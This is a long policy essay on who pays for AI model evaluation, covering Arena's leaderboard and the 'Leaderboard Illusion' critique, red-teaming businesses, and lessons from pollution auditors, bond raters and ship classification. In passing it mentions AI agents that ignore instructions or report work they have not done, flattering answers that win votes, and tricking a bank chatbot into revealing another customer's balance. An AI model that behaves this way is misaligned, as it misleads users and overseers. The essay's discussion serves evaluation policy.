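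Two of Arena's main investors also have money in companies that it ranks. Arena raised $150 million in January 2026 and another $200 million in October, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures that valued it at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Lightspeed has also invested in Anthropic, and Khosla Ventures in OpenAI. These investments do not show that either firm influences the scores, but METR would refuse money from people in a similar position.

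### Choosing the best of 27

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed criticism of the ranking, came out in April 2025, five months before Arena began selling evaluations. It uses records of about two million contests between 243 models from 42 developers, and a sample of contests gathered from the site between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models that developers were testing under false names.

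"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private versions from Meta on Arena in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 counting Arena's separate ranking for models that interpret images. The paper found ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. A developer could test many versions, see all the scores and publish only the best.

This practice can raise a score even if the versions are identical. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players who have not all met each other. On Arena's scale, if one model's score is *d* points higher than another's, it should win this share of their contests, leaving ties aside:

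1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time, and a lead of 17 points about 52 per cent. But each score is estimated from a limited number of votes, so some versions will score too high by luck. A developer that publishes only its highest score is therefore more likely to publish an overestimate.

Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of one of their models without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The second gap probably reflects both luck and a real difference in quality.

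Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies were within the expected margin of error, so the experiment did not show that anything was wrong. That is correct, but the margin of error allows a developer to gain by picking the best score. The margin on each copy was roughly 21 points either way. If this is the usual 95 per cent interval, a developer that tested 27 identical copies could expect its best score to be about 21 points too high. A model with a 21-point lead would win only 53 per cent of contests, but those points could move it past several rivals when scores are close.

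The two sides disagree most about how large the effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues simulated it but report inconsistent gains, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Arena's argument is stronger, because a score based on 3,000 votes depends less on luck than the experiment's scores did.

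Arena also argued that the advantage fades as new votes arrive. Suppose a model's first 1,000 votes put its score 21 points too high. After another 1,000 votes from users who have no reason to favour it, the error should fall by half, and after 9,000 such votes it should be about 2 points. But a developer gets most of its publicity when it launches a model, which is when the error is largest.

Luck is only part of the advantage. Arena considers it a benefit that developers can use private tests to find their best version. This is fair when the versions differ in ways that matter to users. But if voters prefer a confident or flattering answer to an accurate one, a developer with 27 attempts can also choose the most flattering version.

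Private tests give developers data as well as scores. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena, while 83 models with publicly available weights had together received less than a third. They also trained a model on a mixture containing up to 70 per cent Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions designed to resemble Arena's, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that an AI model judges the answers, so the experiment does not measure a gain on the real ranking. Still, it suggests that the data helps a model learn to score well on this kind of test.

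Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes in the ranking and believed Arena was showing its models too rarely. They disclosed this, and the identical-copies experiment does not depend on their motives. Arena answered that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. But equal rights to test do not remove the problem, because a large developer produces more versions to test.

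### What changed at Arena

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, for example to three. Arena accepted some of the criticism. Under its testing policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena labels a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted since the model's release. It also keeps a public list of the models it has retired, after Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had almost disappeared from contests without announcement, when Arena had officially listed only 47.

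A developer that wants an early place in the ranking must now confirm in writing that it will release the same model that Arena tested. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until Arena can retest it. This makes it harder to win publicity with a version that customers never receive.

But developers can still test several private versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before the test ends. The policy sets no fixed limit on how many versions a developer can test and does not require Arena to publish the number. A reader who sees a new model in first place cannot tell whether it was the developer's only attempt or its fortieth. Publishing the number would let readers discount an early score without revealing anything else about the versions that failed.

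Developers have much less control once a model is public. Arena cannot pause or stop a public model's test after it begins, and it publishes the score even if it is bad. The developer of a popular public model cannot prevent a bad result by refusing to pay, as the developer in our $2 million example could, because Arena ranks the model whether or not the developer pays.

Arena has published a fraction of its data and the code that calculates the ranking. Outsiders can find errors in the method, but they cannot confirm every score without the rest of the data.

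Singh and colleagues described practices from before Arena sold evaluations, so its fees did not cause those practices. Arena already depended on developers for new models, which attracted visitors. Now it also depends on some developers for revenue, which makes a strict rule more expensive. A limit of three private versions would restrict the service its customers pay for.

Artificial Analysis, another company that publishes free rankings and sells more detailed work to businesses, relies mainly on fixed tests instead of visitors' votes. It can run the same test on every released model, and flattering answers don't score higher. But developers can learn to do well on fixed tests, while Arena's visitors ask new questions every day.

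### Can rankings pay for safety research?

In October 2026, Arena released an Alignment Index, meant to measure how AI systems depart from human values in real use. According to Arena, it compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which AI agents worked on tasks for real users. Of the three ties, this one has come closest to a harbour light, because customers had paid to learn which models people preferred and the company used its platform to publish information about safety.

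The index is suited to common failures, such as an agent that ignores an instruction or reports work it has not done. It is much less suited to rare ones. If Arena divided the sessions equally, each model had about 3,300. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions would have a 72 per cent chance of never appearing in that sample. Most visitors also don't want to build a weapon or break into a company's network, so their sessions provide little evidence of what a model would do for someone who does.

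An evaluator could use profits from a ranking to hire specialists for those tests. Arena has more than enough revenue to pay for our $2 million test, but its investors expect a return, and the test would not obviously attract visitors or customers. Arena has little reason to study dangers that its users never encounter, just as no port had much reason to light the Eddystone.

### Red-teaming sold with security software

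Many businesses that build products on AI models will pay someone to attack those products. A bank that is about to launch a chatbot wants to know whether a customer could trick it into revealing another customer's balance. The tester can give the bank a list of successful attacks and then sell it software that blocks them. A bank that refuses to pay gets little use from either the list or the software.

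Security companies have bought several firms that do this work. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, F5 bought CalypsoAI and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera. All three acquired firms offered ways to both attack and defend AI systems. In March 2026, the AI developer OpenAI also announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes open-source software for testing AI applications.

The two kinds of buyer affect independence differently. Protect AI now belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which does not build frontier models, so it can still test them as a third party. But Palo Alto Networks profits from selling protection, so it has reason to publicise attacks that its own software can stop and to say less about those it cannot. It is under pressure to raise alarm, unlike an evaluator whose client wants a good grade.

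Promptfoo's staff would no longer be a third party when they tested OpenAI's models. Rival developers would also have reason to keep unreleased models away from a team owned by a competitor. Outsiders can still use the open-source code that Promptfoo has already released, so the sale would reduce their access to independent testers more than their access to tools.

Frontier developers also hire outside testers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the main American developers, divides this work into three kinds: checking the developer's own tests, testing the model by methods the outsiders choose, and supplying expertise and staff that the developer lacks. For example, a biologist might supply expertise by helping to design a test of dangerous laboratory skills.

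Extra expertise is the easiest to sell, since the developer would otherwise have to hire its own biologist. It is also the least useful to outsiders. The Forum describes this work as less about evaluating safety claims than about designing specialised assessments or adding capacity at busy times.

Checking the developer's tests is more useful to the public. Suppose a company has promised stronger safeguards once its model can carry out AI research alone, and reports that the model falls just short of that level. An outside tester could repeat the tests and find that the model reaches it after a small change in wording. The Forum recognises the value of repeating tests when results are this close. But the developer would then have to pay for the safeguards as well as the tester, and the Forum's members decide when to bring in outsiders and how much they may examine.

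Red-teaming can still produce public findings when a fault extends beyond one client. If an attack on the bank's chatbot works because of a weakness in the underlying model, every other company that uses the model may be exposed. The bank can block the attack on its own chatbot and ask the tester to keep quiet. The tester could instead insist on a contract that lets it report such faults to the model's developer and publish them once they are fixed, without naming the bank.

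Such a clause would make each private job fund a small amount of public evaluation, at very little cost to the bank. It would cover only the faults that testers came across while working for a client, and the bank would not pay them to look for others. A client that disliked the clause could hire a security company that did not ask for it.

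## What happens to the findings when the evaluated company pays?

An evaluator that sells certificates, private tests or red-teaming usually sells them to the company it evaluates, so its next contract depends on a company that its current report may embarrass. Pollution auditors, bond raters and accountants have long been paid the same way, and their history shows how much this can distort findings and what reduces the distortion.

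### When honesty pays

Suppose an evaluator finds a serious fault in a client's model. It can write a harsh report that describes the fault in full, or a soft one that calls it minor. Let *V* be the future profit the evaluator expects from this client, and *q* the chance that a harsh report loses the client. Let *p* be the chance that someone exposes a soft report, and *R* the value of the reputation the evaluator would then lose. On average, a harsh report costs the evaluator *q* × *V* and a soft one costs it *p* × *R*, so honesty pays when:

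*pR* > *qV*

If a client is worth $5 million to an evaluator and a harsh report has a 50 per cent chance of losing that client, honesty costs the evaluator $2.5 million on average. If a soft report has only a 5 per cent chance of being exposed, honesty is more profitable only when the evaluator's reputation is worth more than $50 million. A large accountancy firm has that much to lose, but a start-up with thirty staff probably does not.

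A regulator could change the result without changing the evaluator. If it assigned evaluators to developers at random, a harsh report would hardly affect an evaluator's chance of future work, though a small risk, say 2 per cent, would remain because the developer might find other ways to punish the evaluator. The regulator could also have someone else repeat one evaluation in five. If a repeat test always exposed a soft report, and soft reports in the other four-fifths still had a 5 per cent chance of exposure, *p* would rise to 24 per cent.

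| Arrangement | *q* | *p* | Reputation above which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses its evaluator | 50% | 5% | $50 million |
| Developer chooses, and one evaluation in five is repeated | 50% | 24% | $10.4 million |
| Random assignment | 2% | 5% | $2 million |
| Random assignment, and one evaluation in five is repeated | 2% | 24% | $420,000 |

Random assignment has the larger effect in this example, but on its own it is easy to undermine, because the developer can still bribe the evaluator. An evaluator whose reputation is worth $2 million and who has a 5 per cent chance of exposure would profit from any bribe above $100,000. With repeat tests, the bribe would have to exceed $480,000.

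The condition leaves out conscience and the law, which keep some evaluators honest even when honesty is unprofitable. It also assumes that exposure loses an evaluator business. If most developers prefer a lenient evaluator, a reputation for leniency may attract clients. Exposure then hurts the evaluator only if customers or regulators stop accepting its reports.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that included both reforms. Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and to the state's pollution control board.

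The board thought the audit reports were too unreliable to use and gave them only a cursory review, even though the rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the board decertify a firm that filed a false report. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but the measurements and visits for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

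The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a reformed system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund of money raised for the study. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

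Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants above the legal limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found 59 per cent above it. The auditors' readings were also bunched just below the limit, and the colleges' readings were not. If the bunching had come from plants cleaning up only as much as the law required, both sets of readings would have shown it.

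| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that falsely showed compliance | 29% | About 5% |

The reforms reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. This means that the higher pay attracting better auditors does not explain the result.

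The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed system than in the comparison group. This estimate is less certain than the one for reporting, because much of the difference came from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, though they had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

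Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the board mostly reserved its severe penalties for extreme pollution. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports changed what factories did because a regulator was ready to punish the worst polluters. An AI evaluator's report would have less effect on a developer that faced no penalty for a bad result.

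Better auditing also could not cover plants that avoided it. Under either system, roughly three plants in ten filed no audit each year, although the law allowed the board to close them for this. Some had reason to think they were exempt, but Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants under the old system chose not to file.

### What the experiment cannot separate

Every plant in the reformed group got randomly assigned auditors, central payment, higher fees and repeat measurements together. The Gujarat experiment therefore shows that the package worked, but not how much each part contributed or whether a central fund alone would make auditors honest. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would gain business from a reputation for leniency, whoever paid the fees.

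There is weaker evidence about the separate effects of two of the reforms. Accuracy pay began a year after the other reforms, and the pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, provided nothing else changed at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system when a college had recently checked their work, probably because they had realised that anyone's readings might be checked.

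Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher fees would have achieved much without the checks, since auditors could have kept the extra money and continued inventing readings. The fees probably still mattered, because an auditor that receives 24,000 rupees for work that costs 40,000 loses money by doing it properly, even if nobody pressures it to lie.

They estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive. The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors they were checking, and would then have needed oversight themselves.

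### When bond issuers began to pay

A bond rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay the American agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) for ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For those four years, the same bond could have a Moody's rating paid for by its issuer and an S&P rating paid for by investors.

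*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bond market cannot explain this, because it would have raised both agencies' ratings.

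On average, ratings rose by only about a fifth of a category. This lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer $51,000 a year.

Jiang and colleagues found that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it could expect higher fees, so that *V* was largest, or where the issuer had weaker credit and so had most to gain from a soft report. The higher ratings could have been more accurate if S&P had been too strict before 1974 or if contact with issuers had given it better information, but then its ratings should have risen across the board.

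More recent studies suggest the same. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

### The failures before 2008

The distortion was far more damaging in the market for securities built from home loans. An investment bank would combine thousands of loans, pay an agency to rate claims on the repayments, and sell those claims to investors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on how to oversee AI evaluators, describes how a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on these ratings, and securities backed by risky loans carried the top rating until the American housing market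 collapsed.

A corporate borrower might issue a bond every few years, whereas one investment bank could bring an agency a steady stream of mortgage deals. An agency that offended the bank risked losing all of them. In the honesty condition, *V* had grown, and *p* stayed low because few of the loans had gone bad while house prices were rising.

In 2012, the economists Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro published a model of the credit rating market. In it, an agency privately learns whether an investment is good or bad and offers to sell the issuer a rating. If the issuer dislikes the rating, it doesn't pay, and investors never see the rating. Some investors allow for the agency's motives, while others take ratings at face value. The agency inflates the rating when the extra fee is worth more than the expected damage to its reputation. This is more likely in a boom, when more investors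 take ratings at face value and a bad investment is less likely to be found out.

In the same model, competition between agencies can make matters worse. An issuer can buy the more favourable of two agencies' ratings, and each agency has less future profit to protect than a monopolist would. More AI evaluators would likewise help only if developers could not shop among them.

Ignorance does not fully explain the bad ratings, because at least one agency already employed people who could see the problem. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of this agency, where one team rated complex debt securities and another monitored them afterwards. The monitoring team, which was less involved in winning business, judged the securities more accurately, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

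### The reputation defence

The serious reply from raters and auditors is that they sell credibility, so one lenient report, if exposed, could cost them far more than any client pays. *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), from the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that having issuers pay for ratings gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that securities with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years, even among the mortgage-backed securities caught up in the crisis of 2008–09.

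This shows that the agencies could tell better securities from worse ones, but not that the grades were right. Suppose investors expect 1 per cent of top-rated securities and 10 per cent of middle-rated ones to default. If the true figures are 15 and 50 per cent, the agencies have ranked the securities correctly, but investors who trusted the top grade still lose a great deal of money.

The defence has better support for its point that charging someone else does not guarantee honesty. In *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found signs that an agency paid by investors also inflated some ratings, to suit investors who wanted to hold riskier bonds.

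Duflo and colleagues found evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more. Yet 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance, so this premium was evidently too small to prevent widespread false reporting.

The collapse of the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen shows how much an auditor can lose. Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. The total was well under 1 per cent of Andersen's annual worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion. In 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

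Andersen appears to have had a strong financial reason to be strict. Suppose it valued Enron at ten years of fees, or $520 million, and thought a harsh audit had a 50 per cent chance of losing the client. If its reputation was worth one year's revenue, a strict audit would have made financial sense unless the chance of a lenient one being exposed was below about 3 per cent. Andersen may have thought the chance was that low. But the partner in charge of Enron, who ran the audit, had different incentives from the firm as a whole. He could lose the most important client of his career by being strict, while most of the damage from a scandal would fall on colleagues who had never worked for Enron.

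By contrast, the bond raters Moody's and S&P survived the financial crisis and still dominate the business. Both had made the same mistake, so investors had no obviously better agency to turn to. Financial rules also required many investors to use ratings. If a government required companies to hire evaluators from a short approved list, reputation could matter less in the same way, because an evaluator's business would depend less on whether anyone believed its findings.

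After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act stopped auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, which reduced how much they could earn from a client. It also created an independent body to inspect auditors' work, which made lenient audits riskier. But companies continued to choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, had supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt this.

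### A few large clients

An audit team in Gujarat could work for up to 15 plants a year, so a fully booked team that lost one would lose about 7 per cent of its work. An evaluator with five frontier developers as clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left, or more if that client was the largest. The other four might also hear that the evaluator was difficult to work with.

The small number of evaluators has the opposite effect. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety evaluation. If a law made every developer hire an evaluator, developers would struggle to replace one they disliked, and *q* would fall. That advantage would last only until less careful firms entered the market to meet the new demand.

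A small field also makes random assignment harder. Evaluators specialise, with SecureBio working on biological risks and Apollo Research mainly on deception by AI systems. If only one organisation can do a test well, random assignment is impossible. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes that an independent committee assign evaluators by competence and rotate the work where several are qualified. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the necessary skills, but could not pick a replacement.

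An evaluator's staff may want to please a developer for the sake of future jobs as well as fees, since frontier developers pay very well. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests a cooling-off period before evaluators can join a developer's competitors, mainly to protect the developer's secrets. It notes that some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. A similar wait before joining the evaluated developer itself would give staff less reason to write a lenient report in the hope of being hired.

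The evaluator may also want to sell the developer other services. *Key Institutional Considerations* draws on Sarbanes-Oxley to argue that evaluators should not sell repairs or advice to companies they evaluate. This conflicts with the most natural way to finance red-teaming, selling it alongside security software. A security company could still test one client and protect another, but it would lose the convenience of selling both services to the same client.

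### Failures that nobody traces to a report

When a company defaults on a bond, investors know the date and can look up the rating. An AI failure is much harder to connect with an evaluation. Criminals rarely reveal which model helped them, and the model may have changed several times since the evaluator tested it. The evaluator can also say, perhaps truthfully, that the failure fell outside the scope of its work.

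An evaluator's track record is weak evidence of how well it estimates the risk of rare disasters. Suppose it reports a 1 per cent chance that each of ten models will cause a disaster within a year, when the true chance is 5 per cent. If the risks are independent, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of the models will cause a disaster that year. If the true chance were 1 per cent, as reported, that figure would be 90 per cent, so a year without a disaster does little to show that the evaluator was right.

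Ten years without a disaster would be much more informative, because if each model had a 5 per cent yearly risk, all ten would avoid disaster for that long less than 1 per cent of the time. But developers replace their models far too quickly for anyone to collect such a record.

A second evaluator could check the findings without the wait by repeating the test on a copy of the model that the developer saved on the day of the evaluation. If the original test and the repeat each cost $2 million, repeating one in five would add an average of $400,000 to each evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations* suggests checking a mixture of randomly chosen evaluations, those with the most serious consequences, and those that attract credible complaints. It also suggests reserving money for repeat tests that neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto.

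This works best for measurements similar to a pollution reading, such as how often a model completes a cyberattack. It works less well for a judgment that a developer's monitoring is adequate, because two honest evaluators may disagree about that. A disagreement would not prove that the first evaluator had been lenient.

Judgments of this kind also leave more room for bias that the evaluator doesn't notice. Some psychologists argue that auditors who are deeply involved with a client cannot be impartial however hard they try. In Gujarat, the same firms reported very differently under different incentives, but they were measuring chemicals, which takes less judgment. An evaluator who has spent a month with a developer's staff may sincerely come to see a fault as they do, and the threat of exposure will not deter a mistake the evaluator doesn't notice.

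### Access as a further lever

The honesty condition also applies to evaluators that take no fees. If an evaluator needs a developer's unreleased models for its research, and losing them would harm it as much as losing $5 million, then *V* is $5 million even though the developer pays it nothing. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access.

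Independent researchers have even less protection. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that people who probe models without a developer's agreement risk losing access or facing legal threats. This has led to calls for a "safe harbour", a promise by developers not to punish good-faith research.

Central payment would therefore remove only part of a developer's influence. In Gujarat, the pollution board told plants which auditor they had to use. A fund that assigned evaluators to AI developers would need similar authority. Without it, a developer could turn away an evaluator it disliked, or let the evaluator in and show it very little.

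### Rules for independence

Evaluators have begun to set their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, which started in December 2025, set out its minimum conditions in a standard called AEF-1. Staff of METR, Transluce and Epoch AI helped write it. Its rules on independence cover conflicts of interest and pay that depends on the outcome.

The simplest threat to honesty is a fee that depends on the result. If a developer pays $1 million for a pass and nothing for a fail, the evaluator loses the fee by reporting a fault. Bond raters faced a similar problem, and in 2008 they reached an agreement with New York's attorney general that required issuers to pay up front. But a fixed fee protects only the evaluator's income from the current report. The developer can pay in full for a harsh evaluation and hire someone else next year, so a fixed fee doesn't change *q* or *V* for later contracts.

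A shared standard can also prevent a developer from getting looser terms by going to another member of the Forum, if every member insists on the same ones. The developer can still go to an evaluator outside the Forum, unless its customers or a regulator insist on the standard. METR also promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest that it cannot remove. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but does little to change the evaluator's incentives.

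### Choosing and paying

In an appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues warn that "auditee pays" can turn audits into "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they audit. The alternatives they list include payment by insurers, by business customers, from a regulator-run fund, and through an industry levy. They recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence on how well they work.

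Their caution is reasonable. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no market in which someone other than the audited company hired the auditor, which helps explain why the evidence is so thin. The Gujarat reforms are promising, but they changed several things at once, and pollution is much easier to measure than AI safety.

Still, the honesty condition gives some guidance, because it depends on who can dismiss the evaluator and who checks its work, and the company that pays need not do either. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, can order an outside review of a firm and appoint the reviewer itself, while the firm pays. An AI developer could likewise pay for an evaluator that someone else chose.

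Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool money in a common fund. If each company could still pick its own evaluator, or withdraw its contribution after a harsh report, the fund would hide the payment but leave evaluators under pressure to soften their findings. An evaluator would have less reason to do so if a developer paid it directly but could not choose or dismiss it.

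## Can insurers, investors or users pay instead?

An insurer pays when a ship or building it insures is destroyed, so it has reason to want them strictly evaluated. Investors and consumers also lose money when they trust a bad product. All three groups have paid for evaluations of other people's products, in some cases for decades. But in shipping, fire safety and bond rating, the companies being evaluated eventually took on most of the cost.

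### The underwriters' book

In the eighteenth century, a London underwriter (someone who insures ships and cargoes) had to inspect a ship himself or rely on second-hand reports of its condition. In 1760, underwriters and merchants at Lloyd's Coffee House founded a society to collect this information for all of them. Its register, first published in 1764, graded each ship's hull with a letter and its equipment with a number, so the best ships were "A1". The society used subscriptions to the register to pay retired sea captains and other experienced men to inspect ships, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The technical staff of Lloyd's Register*. It did not charge for surveys.

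A subscriber could easily lend the book to someone who had not paid for it. The University of Oxford's *The “A1” Reputation of the Lloyd’s Register of Shipping* describes how the society tried to prevent this with fines and other penalties. The secrecy annoyed shipowners, who had trouble seeing the grades that affected their insurance.

The grades were unfair even with insurers in charge. From 1797, a ship built in London could stay in the first class for thirteen years, but an identical ship built elsewhere in Britain could stay for only eight. Two years later, angry shipowners and merchants launched a rival register, known as the Red Book, and the underwriters' register became known as the Green Book.

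The Red Book had 125 subscribers in 1800 and the Green Book had 233. Most ships appeared in both, so the industry was paying twice for much of the same information. By 1833 the two books had only 238 subscribers between them. The underwriters had admitted in 1829 to losing an average of £500 a year for 20 years, which matches a fall in the value of their stock from £12,000 to £2,000. The shipowners were using their own money to keep the Red Book going. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Lloyd's Register Of Shipping* attributes the registers' 1834 merger to this lack of subscribers.

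### Why shipowners began to pay

The merged society, Lloyd's Register, attracted 721 subscribers in its first year at a basic price of three guineas (£3.15), down from ten. That would have brought in about £2,270, and London's four main marine insurance companies agreed to pay another £420 between them. But the society also wanted better surveyors. It employed 13 in the ports at an average of £150 to £200 a year and paid its first Principal Surveyor £500, for a total of £2,450 to £3,100. Some subscribers paid more than three guineas, but income from the book could barely have covered the surveyors' salaries, let alone printing and a London office.

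Shipowners seem to have made up the difference. The shipping blog Codie says book sales could not pay for the new surveys, the government refused to help, and owners' fees became the main source of income after 1834. The blog gives no references, but the salary figures make its account plausible. By about 1960 the society's income came from survey fees, according to a newspaper article in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive.

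The cost of good surveys is therefore the best-supported reason for the change, and the long rivalry had left the society with little money to pay for them. People who read the book without paying probably left it with even less. The penalties show that the underwriters worried about this, but not how many subscriptions they lost. Once owners paid for surveys, the society had much less reason to keep the grades secret, because an owner who had paid for an A1 wanted everyone to know.

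Owners were willing to pay because underwriters still relied on the grades. A ship built to the society's rules had a lower insurance premium, which offset part of the survey fee. Insurers could now get the information they wanted without paying for most of the surveys.

The society tried to protect its surveyors from shipowners' influence. Its committee had eight merchants, eight underwriters and eight shipowners. The society barred surveyors from investing in ships they inspected and paid them three or four times as much as a skilled city worker. According to the Oxford history, it also often moved them between ports to keep them from getting too close to local shipbuilders. But *Local knowledge, global change* (Jones, 2023) found from the society's employment records that most of the first surveyors spent their whole surveying careers in one port. One of them, John Brunton of Sunderland,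 was a local shipbuilder who had nearly gone bankrupt the year before.

Owners could also go to a competitor. In 1873 the society's secretary complained that if Lloyd's Register gave a ship an eight-year class, its rival Bureau Veritas would give it nine. He was not a neutral witness, but he admitted that his own society had made concessions too.

Lloyd's Register did sometimes refuse to give way to shipowners. In 1874 it threatened to remove ships from the register if their owners loaded them so heavily that the deck sat too close to the water. The owners of one steamer sued after the ship lost its classification, and they lost. By 1888 the society classed 58 per cent of the world's shipping capacity, so losing a client would have hurt it less than it would hurt an evaluator with only five developers as clients.

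### Fire insurers and boiler owners

American fire insurance followed a similar path. The electrical engineer William Merrill checked the safety of the electrical exhibits at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, then founded a testing bureau for the fire insurers' national board. The bureau, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), ran its first test in March 1894, on insulation material (Electronic Design).

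Insurers supported UL directly for about 22 years. According to the company history *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, they stopped once manufacturers' testing fees covered the costs. Popular Electronics' *Behind the UL Label* (1955) reported that manufacturers' fees were by then UL's only source of money.

In between, UL had started selling labels to manufacturers. It began putting them on safety products in 1906, and by 1923 more than six million fire extinguishers carried its mark, according to UL's *Lessons Learned From Chicago’s Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire*. Insurers could set their prices using private test reports, but a label in a shop could also help manufacturers sell extinguishers. Insurers still benefited from safer products after they stopped paying for the tests.

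German boiler owners paid for inspections of their own equipment. In 1865, a boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person, and more than 20 businessmen responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers, according to Tech Policy Press. The association grew into the first TÜV, one of the inspection organisations that now test cars and many other products in Germany.

This was a form of "auditee pays", but the owners had good reason to want a strict inspector. A brewer who ignored a cracked boiler could lose his brewery, and an association that insured its members would have to share the cost. AI developers lack much of this incentive, because a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital doesn't damage the developer's own offices or computers. Developers that insured one another would have more reason to demand strict evaluations, because each would have to help pay for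 damage caused by the others' carelessness.

### Free crash ratings

American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959 and still finance it. The Institute crash-tests new cars and publishes its ratings for free. Because insurers fund it, a carmaker cannot stop it from publishing a bad rating by refusing to pay.

Insurers gain from giving the ratings away because the ratings can reduce injuries only if drivers use them to choose safer cars or carmakers use them to redesign cars that did badly. Crashes are also common enough for insurers to check the ratings against their own claims, so they would soon find out if a highly rated car kept producing serious injuries.

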